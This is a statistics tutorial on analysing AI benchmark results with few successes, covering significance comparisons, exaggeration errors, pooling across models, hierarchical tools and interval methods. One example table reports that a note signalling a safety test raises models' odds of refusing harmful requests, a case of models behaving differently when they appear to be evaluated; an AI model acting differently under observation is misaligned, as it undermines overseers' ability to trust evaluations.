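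Researchers often skip the direct comparison. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed a sex-dependent effect. In 111, the researchers tested the effect separately in females and males and treated the different p-values as evidence of a sex difference. An earlier survey, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found that researchers who needed to compare the two effects tested the difference only 29% of the time.

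Researchers also make this mistake when they compare two features in one regression. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* describes a study of homosexuality in which the number of older brothers was a significant predictor and the number of older sisters was not. The difference between the two effects appears not to have been significant. Similarly, a significant slope for program length and a non-significant one for function calls would not show that length matters more.

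### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on Project Euler

In the contamination study by Roberts and colleagues, for example, GitHub presence was significant for GPT-4 (odds ratio 1.476, p = 0.005) but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo (1.274, p = 0.100) on the earlier Project Euler tasks. A reader could easily misread these results as showing that only GPT-4 benefited from copies of the tasks on GitHub.

The logarithms of the odds ratios are 0.389 and 0.242, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.140 and 0.150. If the estimates are independent, the comparison is

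(0.389 − 0.242)/√(0.140² + 0.150²) = 0.147/0.204 = 0.72

which gives p = 0.47. GPT-4's odds ratio could be anywhere from 22% smaller to 73% larger than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

Both models attempted the same 765 tasks, so their estimates are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error of the difference to 0.145 and the p-value to 0.31. The difference would be significant only if the correlation were about 0.87 or higher.

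Unequal numbers of successes explain only a small part of why one model's result is significant and the other's is not. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had had GPT-4's smaller standard error, its p-value would have been 0.08 instead of 0.10. Most of the gap between the two p-values comes from the difference between the two models' estimates, which chance could easily produce.

Roberts and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-Turbo's association as slightly more moderate than GPT-4's, and call the models' odds ratios mostly similar in direction and size. They do not claim that the models differ here, but their list of contributions names only GPT-4 as likely to have been exposed to Codeforces and Project Euler.

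### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on Codeforces

The two models look much more different on Codeforces. Roberts and colleagues stress that GPT-4 is the only model whose intervals for GitHub presence before and after the cutoff do not overlap, and they take this as support for their conclusion that GPT-4 memorised tasks. This is better reasoning than comparing significance labels because it addresses whether the association changed at the cutoff. They interpret the decline in performance after the cutoff as evidence of contamination in both models, and don't treat GPT-3.5-Turbo's overlapping intervals as evidence against it.

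Non-overlapping intervals are a stricter requirement than a significant difference. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂) apart, but independent estimates differ significantly when they are only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²) apart. With equal standard errors, the first distance is 41% larger. An article in The Psychologist gives a similar figure, around 40%, and notes that correlation between the estimates changes the comparison.

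The table tests the changes directly. It uses the published intervals and treats all the estimates as independent.

| Fall in the log odds ratio at the cutoff | Estimate | SE | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests: GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 5.6 | below 0.001 |
| All tests: GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| All tests: difference between the models | 0.034 | 0.012 | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| Public tests only: GPT-4 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
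| Public tests only: GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| Public tests only: difference between the models | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

Judging by the published standard errors for all tests, GPT-4's association fell significantly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These results, unlike those for Project Euler, support a real difference between the models.

But those standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if the many unit tests of one program were independent. If they were just over 1.5 times as large, which corresponds to a dispersion of about 2.3, the difference between the models would no longer be significant. Correlation between the models has the opposite effect. If it were 0.5, the difference would remain significant until the standard errors were about 2.1 times as large.

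The public tests have much wider intervals and show no sign of a difference between the models. GPT-4's intervals before and after the cutoff overlap on these tests even though the change is significant with the published errors, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference.

Roberts and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo's odds ratio after the cutoff was 1.014 (p = 0.081), while GPT-4's was 1.000 (p = 0.988). They suggest this may be because GPT-3.5-Turbo saw more of the later tasks during training. The two odds ratios differ by only 1.3 standard errors (p = 0.20), so the difference may be due to chance. On the public tests, both models had an odds ratio of 0.998 after the cutoff.

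Two significant results can also differ from each other. Before the cutoff, the association on all tests was significant for both models, but GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.044 was more than four standard errors above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 1.023, based on the published errors. A table that marked only which results were significant would not show this difference.

### Why the significant estimate is usually too large

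Even if the one significant model has a real effect, the estimate of that effect is likely to be too large. With few successes, the standard error is large, so only a large estimate can reach significance. Selecting estimates for significance exaggerates effects even when the estimates are unbiased, and this adds to the small-sample bias described earlier.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend working out what would happen if researchers repeated the same study many times. They start from an assumed true effect and calculate:

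- the power, which is the probability of a significant result;
- the wrong-sign rate (Type S error), which is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction;
- the exaggeration ratio (Type M error), which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, power is 80% and significant estimates are only 12% too large on average. If it is one standard error from zero, power is 17% and significant estimates average about 2.5 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%.

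The selection is easy to see in logistic regression with few successes, because only a few results are possible. Suppose a model has 16 successes on a benchmark with equal numbers of short and long tasks, and successes are rare in both groups. The estimated odds ratio is then close to the number of successes on short tasks divided by the number on long tasks. If the true odds ratio is 2, each success has a 2/3 probability of being on a short task.

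| Invented example: successes on short and long tasks | Estimated odds ratio | Fisher's exact p | Probability if the true odds ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 5 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 20.8% |
| 12 and 4 | 3.0 | 0.077 | 17.3% |
| 13 and 3 | 4.3 | 0.021 | 10.7% |
| 14 and 2 | 7.0 | 0.004 | 4.6% |
| 15 and 1 | 15 | 0.0005 | 1.2% |
| 16 and 0 | infinite | 0.00003 | 0.2% |

The least uneven significant split is 13 to 3. The chance of a split at least this uneven is about 17%, so the study would miss the effect about five times out of six. When it did find the effect, the estimated odds ratio would be at least 4.3, more than twice the true value. The most accurate estimate in the table, 2.2, has a p-value of 0.21, so a researcher who reported only significant results would not publish it.

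A less conservative test helps somewhat. With the mid-p-value, a split of 12 to 4 is just significant (p = 0.049) and power rises to 34%. The smallest significant odds ratio is 3.0, still 50% too large.

Wrong signs are very rare in this example, but they become common if the true effect is small. If the true odds ratio were 1.1, only 2.4% of studies would be significant by Fisher's test, and 27% of those would show the model doing better on *long* tasks.

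### Choosing the true effect to assume

All these calculations depend on the assumed effect, so Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time (p = 0.015). Most known influences shift the sex ratio of births by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result in a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

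The same calculation is possible for GPT-4's association on Project Euler, using its standard error of 0.140 and a normal approximation. The exaggeration ratio applies to the logarithm of the odds ratio.

| Assumed true odds ratio | Power | Wrong-sign rate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.044, GPT-4's estimate on Codeforces | 6% | 19% | 7.7 |
| 1.2 | 26% | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| 1.476, the Project Euler estimate itself | 80% | practically 0% | 1.1 |

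The last row assumes that the true effect equals the significant estimate. Any result with p = 0.005 would appear to have about 80% power under that assumption, so the row doesn't show that the study was well designed. The first row may be too pessimistic. On Project Euler the models had to give a number without running any code, so a memorised answer could matter much more than on Codeforces. The true odds ratio seems likely to be between 1.044 and 1.476, in which case GPT-4's estimate is probably too high.

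Some statisticians doubt that these calculations are useful. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman himself wrote that he would not typically use them, because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original paper recommends such calculations both before and after data collection. A researcher who reports all the estimates and intervals has no selection to correct. The calculations are most useful to readers of a paper that highlights its one significant model.

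The blog Replication Index objects to the concern about wrong signs because a two-sided test at the 5% level is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 2.5%, so it already limits errors of direction. This is correct, but the limit applies to all studies, while the wrong-sign rate applies only to significant ones. In the example with 16 successes and a true odds ratio of 1.1, about 0.6% of all studies would be significant in the wrong direction, but these would make up 27% of the significant results.

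### When no significant effect becomes "no effect"

Researchers can also misread the models that did not reach significance. *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models* tested two small models on HumanEval's 164 tasks, of which CodeT5+ solved 26 and CodeGen solved 11. The study's regression of success on the cyclomatic complexity of the expected solution gave the p-value of 0.418 mentioned in the first section, and the correlation between success and complexity was −0.063.

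The introduction reports "no correlation" between the correctness of the generated code and its complexity. It calls this surprising because human programmers' code typically fails more often as it gets more complex. The results section more carefully describes a very weak negative relationship and concludes that complexity alone may not be decisive. Neither section gives the regression coefficient or an interval.

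The other published figures allow a rough reconstruction. A correlation of −0.063 has a p-value of about 0.42 with 164 results and 0.26 with 328, so the analysis probably used one result per task. If those results were CodeT5+'s, with 26 successes, the standard error for a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity would be about

1/√(164 × 0.159 × 0.841) = 0.21

A p-value of 0.418 corresponds to a slope 0.81 standard errors from zero. The odds ratio would then be about 0.84, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.28. If these were CodeGen's results, the interval would be wider, from about 0.42 to 1.43.

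CodeT5+'s results are consistent with the odds of success falling by 45% for each standard deviation of complexity, and also with no fall at all. If the true fall were 30%, a study with these counts would fail to find a significant effect about six times out of ten. A significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ, and the same is true when comparing models with human programmers.

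To argue that complexity hardly matters, researchers would have to decide which effects are negligible and then show that the data exclude anything larger. The usual method is an equivalence test. If they counted odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 per standard deviation as negligible, the whole 90% confidence interval would have to lie within that range. At CodeT5+'s success rate, this would take at least 65 successes, even if the estimated odds ratio were exactly 1.

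## When does pooling the models help?

Eight successes are too few to estimate a useful slope for one model, but 15 such models have 120 successes between them. Pooling uses them all to estimate the effect of a task feature. It works well if the feature affects the models in similar ways and the analyst accounts for the fact that the models' results aren't independent, because they attempted the same tasks.

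### Separate, shared and partly shared slopes

For model j and a task with feature x, an analyst can choose between three regressions:

- Separate fits use log(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ + bⱼx, so each model has its own intercept and slope, and no model's results influence another's.
- Complete pooling uses aⱼ + bx. The models still differ in overall ability, through the intercepts, but they all share one slope.
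- Partial pooling uses aⱼ + bⱼx and assumes that the slopes come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ.

A regression pools groups only when it requires some coefficient to be the same, or similar, across them. Putting all the data in one regression isn't enough. Roberts and colleagues, for example, write their contamination analysis as a single equation in which the intercept and both slopes may change at the training cutoff. Maximum likelihood then gives exactly the same slopes as fitting the data before and after the cutoff separately.

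If m and τ are known, partial pooling replaces each model's estimate b with approximately

m + w(b − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

The weight w is the fraction of a model's distance from the mean that remains after pooling. It falls from near 1 to near 0 as the model's standard error grows. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and an infinite τ gives separate fits.

The next table applies the formula to two models that each attempted 100 short and 100 long tasks. It assumes that m corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.5 and that τ is 0.3, so about 95% of models have true odds ratios between 0.8 and 2.7.

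| Invented example | Short, long tasks solved | Odds ratio, separate fit | Weight w | Odds ratio, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 6, 2 | 3.13 (0.62 to 15.9) | 12% | 1.63 (0.94 to 2.84) |
| 80 successes | 48, 32 | 1.96 (1.10 to 3.49) | 51% | 1.72 (1.14 to 2.60) |

The weaker model has the larger odds ratio in the separate fits but the smaller one after pooling, because almost all of its estimate's distance from the mean could be noise. Pooling can also give a finite estimate for a model whose separate estimate is infinite. For the invented table with 5 successes on 50 short tasks and none on 50 long ones, the same m and τ give a most probable odds ratio of 1.77.

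How much pooling helps depends on how τ compares with the standard error (SE). On the log scale, the expected squared error is SE² for a separate fit, τ² for complete pooling, which uses the mean instead, and τ²SE²/(τ² + SE²) for partial pooling. For the model with 8 successes, these are 0.69, 0.09 and 0.08, so pooling removes almost 90% of the error, and complete pooling is nearly as good as partial. For the model with 80 successes, they are 0.086, 0.090 and 0.044, so partial pooling halves the error but complete pooling doesn't help.

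In practice the analyst has to estimate τ from how much the slopes vary beyond what their standard errors would explain. This is difficult with few models or large standard errors, and the estimate matters most for the weakest models. For the model with 8 successes, the odds ratio would be 1.52 if τ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 2.32 if τ were 1.

### Pooling the two Project Euler estimates

On the earlier Project Euler tasks, the odds ratios for GitHub presence were 1.476 for GPT-4 and 1.274 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only the GPT-4 ratio was significant. The two estimates differ by less than expected from their standard errors, so the usual estimate of τ is zero and partial pooling becomes complete pooling.

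The simplest way to combine the two is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1/SE². With standard errors of 0.139 and 0.149, GPT-4 gets 53% of the weight and GPT-3.5-Turbo 47%:

0.53 × 0.389 + 0.47 × 0.242 = 0.321

The pooled odds ratio is 1.38. If the estimates were independent, the pooled standard error would be 1/√(1/0.139² + 1/0.149²), or 0.102, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 1.13 to 1.68.

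That interval is too narrow because both models attempted the same 765 tasks, and their estimates therefore share some errors. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the models. If the errors were fully correlated, the pooled standard error would be the weighted average of the two models' standard errors, or 0.144, slightly larger than GPT-4's alone.

| Correlation between the two estimates | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
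|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.13 to 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.08 to 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.04 to 1.83 |

The association stays significant in all three rows, so the pooled evidence that widely copied tasks were easier for these models is fairly good. However, having two models doesn't make the evidence twice as strong. The true correlation is unknown, but a bootstrap over tasks could estimate it.

### One set of slopes for 14 configurations

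A study of formal verification shows what pooling can do when some models hardly ever fail. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The models had to write the annotations the proof needs, such as conditions that hold on every pass through a loop. The proof often also needs helpers, which are extra assertions or lemmas that get the verifier past a step it can't prove alone, and the models had to write these too.

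The researchers tested 14 configurations. In half of them, a model made up to five independent attempts. In the other half, it had up to ten attempts and could use the verifier's error messages to repair its work. A success was at least one version that passed the verifier. They fitted one regression to all 1,540 combinations of program and configuration:

log(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ − 0.0735·L − 0.0475·A − 0.5825·H

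L is the number of lines of code, and A and H are the numbers of annotation lines and proof helpers in a human expert's solution. Each configuration has its own intercept, aⱼ, but all configurations share the same slopes.

The best configurations had far too few failures for separate regressions. A combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with repair failed on 2 of the 110 programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, at its better setting, failed on 4. Pooling all 14 configurations gives 605 failures, which is more than enough to estimate three slopes.

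In the regression, each additional proof helper multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.5825), or 0.56. Since a helper is also an annotation line, adding one actually multiplies the odds by closer to 0.53. Faria and colleagues conclude that helpers contribute disproportionately to difficulty. This is right per annotation, but the coefficients depend on the units, and eight more lines of code reduce the odds about as much as one more helper.

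All three slopes have p-values below 0.001 in Wald tests. If these are the usual tests for this regression, they assume that the 1,540 results are independent given the features and configuration. But each program appears 14 times with the same L, A and H, so the regression compares only 110 different programs. The configurations also overlap, because they all come from four models and the two combinations use the same pair.

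The standard errors are therefore probably too small. With 14 results per program and a remaining correlation of r between them, the design effect is about 1 + 13r. A p-value of exactly 0.001 would stop being significant at r = 0.14. The actual p-values may be far smaller, in which case the association would remain significant at a much higher correlation. Faria and colleagues have published their raw results, so anyone could recompute the standard errors clustered by program.

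The shared slope for helpers is also debatable. The repair prompt listed common fixes, many of them proof helpers, so needing helpers may be less of an obstacle with repair than without it. The regression has no term for such a difference. As evidence that the slopes generalise, Faria and colleagues report how well the regression ranked the programs within each configuration. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.80 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one. This supports a common order of difficulty, but it is weaker evidence for equal slopes, because the order can be the same in two configurations even if the curve is much steeper in one of them.

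### Shared slopes predict METR's results better

An analyst can choose between shared and separate slopes by fitting both regressions to part of the data and comparing how well they predict the held-out rest. Researchers have done this twice for METR's time horizons, the time humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

In a research note for METR in March 2026, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve without it and predicted the model's results on the missing tasks. The logistic regression with a single slope shared by all models predicted best of the curves compared, on both measures of error. Barry had first tried pulling the slopes towards their average with a penalty, which is a form of partial pooling. The predictions kept improving as the penalty got stronger, so complete pooling worked best.

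Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in October 2026 with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, using four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures. The exception was one of the three measures that directly score the 50% time horizon. Because the measures overlap heavily and both analyses use METR's tasks, the 12 results are closer to one finding than to 12 independent ones.

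Better predictions from pooling suggest that the differences between the true slopes are small compared with the error in estimating each slope separately. They don't prove that the slopes are equal, and with enough long tasks, separate slopes might predict better.

Whether models share a slope noticeably affects the estimates for strong models, which have few failures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon was about 12 hours with separate slopes and, judging by the adjusted figures in Barry's note, a little over 8 hours with a shared slope. The shared-slope estimate also changed less when Barry tried to correct for errors in the measured human times. It fell by 6%, compared with 36% for the estimate from separate slopes.

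Pooling can also make it practical to fit a more flexible curve. METR fitted a separate flexible curve to each model, but this did not improve on the shared straight line. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve to all 26 models, and it predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Their curve showed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned in the first section.

But a shared slope doesn't account for correlation between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the shared-slope regression would imply that about 60% of model-task pairs should have all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest regression therefore gives each task its own difficulty, shared by all models, and also allows for correlation between a model's attempts at the same task.

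### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a software package for partial pooling. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiBayES* and argue that evaluation results are nested. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains, and several models usually attempt the same tasks. An analysis that ignores these levels tends to overestimate effects and understate uncertainty.

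With HiBayES, the analyst writes a regression that reflects the nesting and assigns a prior to every unknown, including the variation between groups. The software then draws thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, in proportion to how well each fits the data and the priors. It does this in four separate simulations, which should agree. HiBayES can also compare regressions by their estimated accuracy on new data, which is another way to choose between shared and separate slopes.

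The first worked example in HiBayES pools domains instead of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding tasks, with an estimated success rate of 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%), and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated success rate of 84% (83% to 85%). With this much data, partial pooling hardly changes the estimates. To apply the method to a task feature's effect, the analyst would let the slopes vary between models the way the success rates vary between domains here.

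The prior matters much more with few successes. In the example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two domains actually differ by about 1.8, and thousands of results were enough to outweigh the prior, but eight successes would not be. If τ were 0.1, a typical value under that prior, the estimate for the model with 8 successes in the invented example would keep 1.4% of its distance from the mean. An analyst who copied the prior would find nearly the same slope for all weak models, whatever the data looked like.

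Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for small datasets, with fewer than about 20 results per evaluation. They also argue that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one regression estimates everything together. Shrinkage does protect against false positives, since it pulls back the extreme estimates most likely to come from noise. However, this protection depends on an accurate estimate of τ, because a value that is too large leaves the noise in place.

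They suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe when successes are few, because a model with very few successes would count as equivalent to almost any other. In the invented example, the interval for the model with 80 successes lies inside the interval for the model with 8, both before and after pooling. Yet the separate fits are compatible with the weaker model's odds ratio being anywhere from 0.28 to 8.9 times the stronger model's.

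Some evidence suggests that the approach gives stable results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared it with three alternatives, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a benchmark for AI agents, the approach's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. However, a strong prior produces stable estimates even when it is wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, is more cautious about a related class of regressions in its report AI 800-3. It concludes that, when well specified, these regressions estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and give similar accuracy estimates, but rely on more assumptions.

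Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, object that HiBayES uses non-informative priors and so leaves no room for what the analyst already knows, although the prior in the worked example is quite informative about the variation between domains. Their remedy, which is still useful for small counts, is to repeat the calculation with a set of reasonable priors and report the range of results. This range shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

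### Effects in opposite directions

Pooling can hide a study's most interesting result. In an October 2026 experiment on Indian languages, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for whether a model refused a harmful request, using about 24,000 responses from four models. The table compares two of the pooled odds ratios with the estimates for each model.

| Odds ratio for refusing a harmful request | Safety-test note against no note | Kannada against English |
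|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.63 (2.07 to 3.35) | 5.31 (3.12 to 9.04) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.45 (2.69 to 4.41) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.75) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.69 (2.23 to 3.23) | 0.64 (0.48 to 0.86) |
| Sarvam-M | 2.35 (1.87 to 2.95) | 0.85 (0.64 to 1.13) |
| All four, pooled | 2.85 (2.37 to 3.43) | 0.97 (0.79 to 1.20) |

The pooled odds ratio for the note about a safety test is a fair summary of four similar effects, but the one for Kannada, 0.97, describes none of the models well. On its own, it would imply that the language makes no difference, although Gemma-3-27B's odds of refusing were five times as high in Kannada as in English and Qwen3-32B's were 41% lower. Garg and colleagues say in a table note that the pooled language effects average effects in opposite directions, and they report the languages separately for each model.

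The pooled figure also depends on the pooling method. Averaging the four Kannada estimates with weights of 1/SE² gives 0.79, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.91. This result arises mainly because Gemma-3-27B has the least precise estimate and so the smallest weight, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks that models refuse less in Kannada.

Partial pooling works better here. The four estimates imply a τ of about 0.67, so each model's estimate keeps most of its distance from the mean. Gemma-3-27B's odds ratio becomes about 4.2, and Qwen3-32B's stays near 0.60. This works because every model had enough refusals and non-refusals to estimate the direction of its effect.

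Grouping tasks too broadly causes the same problem within a single model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software, also from the UK AI Security Institute, that pools results across tasks and ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough. Pilditch warns that broad groups reach the required precision sooner but may hide differences in performance. He generally recommends a separate group for each combination of factors that might matter.

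### Testing whether the slopes differ

A feature and a model interact if the feature's slope depends on the model. The likelihood-ratio test from the previous section, which compares separate slopes with a shared one, is a test for such an interaction. With J models, its chi-square distribution has J − 1 degrees of freedom. When only the estimates and standard errors are available, a good approximation is

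Q = Σ (bⱼ − b̄)²/SEⱼ²

where b̄ is the average weighted by 1/SE². For Garg and colleagues' four models, Q must exceed 7.81 to be significant. It is 5.2 for the safety-test note and 58 for Kannada, so the test correctly flags the misleading average. (Both figures treat the models' estimates as independent, which probably understates the evidence for differences.)

The test for a difference between the models' odds ratios is much less likely to detect one when successes are few. Suppose a feature doubles one model's odds of success and halves another's, and each model attempts 100 tasks with the feature and 100 without it. The pooled odds ratio is close to 1. The test detects the difference more than 90% of the time with 80 successes per model, but only about a quarter of the time with 8. With 8 successes per model, one odds ratio would have to be about 17 times the other for the test to have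 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Adding more models helps only a little. If 15 models have 8 successes each and τ is 0.3, the chance of a significant result is about 12%, compared with 66% if they have 80 successes each. Models that solved nothing lower the chance further if the software counts them, because each adds a degree of freedom but nothing to the statistic.

A non-significant interaction is a poor reason to pool models with few successes. The analyst needs another reason to expect similar slopes, such as held-out predictions or earlier results from models with more successes. Few successes also limit partial pooling, because the slope estimates are so noisy that the estimate of τ is often zero even when the true slopes differ. Partial pooling then makes the slopes agree without good evidence that they are similar.

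A more specific question gives the test more power. The analyst can let the slope depend on one property of the models, chosen in advance, instead of giving every model its own slope. In the Dafny study, a single extra coefficient would show whether proof helpers matter less when a model can repair its work. It would compare 440 failures without repair to 165 with repair, instead of estimating a slope from the best configuration's two failures. The standard errors would still have to allow for the 110 programs that all the configurations share.

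## What should a study plan for and report?

Pooling can help when each model has few successes, but it is better to plan for enough successes and report how many there were. The report should start with each model's success rate and an interval for that rate. For a model that solves almost nothing, the interval may be the only useful result.

### An interval for the success rate

If a model solves s of n tasks, the textbook 95% interval for its success rate is

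s/n ± 1.96·√((s/n)(1 − s/n)/n)

GPT-4 solved 0 of 72 later Project Euler tasks. The formula then gives 0 ± 0, as if the model could never solve such a task. A bootstrap gives the same answer, because every resample consists of 72 failures. Three other intervals avoid this:

- The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of s/n. With no successes, this means p² ≤ 3.84·p(1 − p)/n, so the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).
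- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit does the same for high counts.
- The beta interval is Bayesian. It starts from a uniform prior, in which all success rates are equally likely. The results turn this into a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and the interval cuts off 2.5% at each end.

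| 95% interval | 0 of 72 | 1 of 72 | 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.3% to 4.1% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 5.1% | 0.2% to 7.5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 5.0% | 0.04% to 7.5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.03% to 4.9% | 0.3% to 7.4% | 2.2% to 11.2% |

If a model solves none of n tasks, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n on its success rate p, or 4.2% for 72 tasks. The chance of failing all n tasks, if they are independent, is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when n·log(1 − p) = log(0.05), or about −3. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is then about 3/n. Clopper-Pearson's limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, because it uses a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

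The rule also gives the number of tasks a study needs. To show that a model's success rate is below 1%, a researcher needs to observe no successes on about 300 tasks. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are not enough, because attempts at the same task are correlated.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). Even with 100 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and beta intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at all sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was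 wider than necessary.

Averaging over all success rates overstates the textbook interval's coverage for weak models. If a model's true rate is 2% and it attempts 100 tasks, exact binomial probabilities show that the textbook interval contains the true rate 87% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the model solves no tasks, which happens on 13% of benchmarks. The Wilson and beta intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson 98%. Drawing the true rates uniformly also favours the beta interval, which assumes a uniform distribution. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions and found that the beta interval could be too wide on small benchmarks, though the problem faded fairly quickly as tasks were added.

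Arawjo (2026) looked more closely at the extremes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using 12 true rates from 2% to 98% on benchmarks of up to 100 tasks.

| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% |
| Jeffreys (beta with a weaker prior) | 95.6% | 89.0% |
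| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The textbook interval's worst result comes from benchmarks with no successes, where the interval has zero width. With ten tasks and a true rate of 2%, for example, 82% of benchmarks have no successes, so the interval can contain the true rate at most 18% of the time.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and built it into evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods automatically. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice if coverage must never fall below 95%. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 tasks, and evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15. That cut-off is too lenient for a regression because it is based on the number of tasks instead of the number of successes, so a model with 3 successes in 200 tasks would pass.

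For odds ratios, Bowyer and colleagues compared exact intervals based on Fisher's test with a Bayesian alternative. The exact intervals were infinitely wide in 17% of simulations with 10 tasks per group and in 1.9% with 100. The Bayesian method draws many pairs of success rates from the two beta distributions, computes the odds ratio for each pair and takes the middle 95% of those ratios. Its intervals had excellent coverage at every sample size. For the invented table with 5 successes on 50 short tasks and none on 50 long ones, the Bayesian interval runs from about 1.2 to 270. As with Firth's method, the upper limit is finite only because of the prior.

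### How many successes does a regression need?

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are short and half are long, successes are rare, and the true odds ratio is R. Of s successes, about sR/(1 + R) will be on short tasks and s/(1 + R) on long ones. Adding the reciprocals of these two counts and taking the square root gives

SE = (1 + R)/√(sR)

For 80% power at the 5% level, the true log odds ratio must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so the number of successes needed is

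s = 7.85·(1 + R)²/(R·(log R)²)

| True odds ratio | Successes needed | Expected split, short and long | Chance of no success on long tasks | Tasks needed at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 199 | 119, 80 | practically 0 | 3,980 |
| 2 | 74 | 49, 25 | practically 0 | 1,480 |
| 3 | 35 | 26, 9 | practically 0 | 700 |
| 5 | 22 | 18, 4 | 1.8% | 440 |
| 10 | 18 | 16, 2 | 18% | 360 |

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a model that solves 5% of them has about 8 successes, which is too few for any row of the table.

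The approximation is less reliable for the last row. In 18% of such studies, no long task is solved, and a Wald test would miss the effect even though these data show it most strongly. Fisher's exact test does much better, with a power of about 98% at 18 successes and 81% at nine. Because counts change in whole steps, its power dips to 77% and 74% at 10 and 11 successes, then stays above 80% from 12. For an effect this large, a researcher should calculate the power of the planned test directly.

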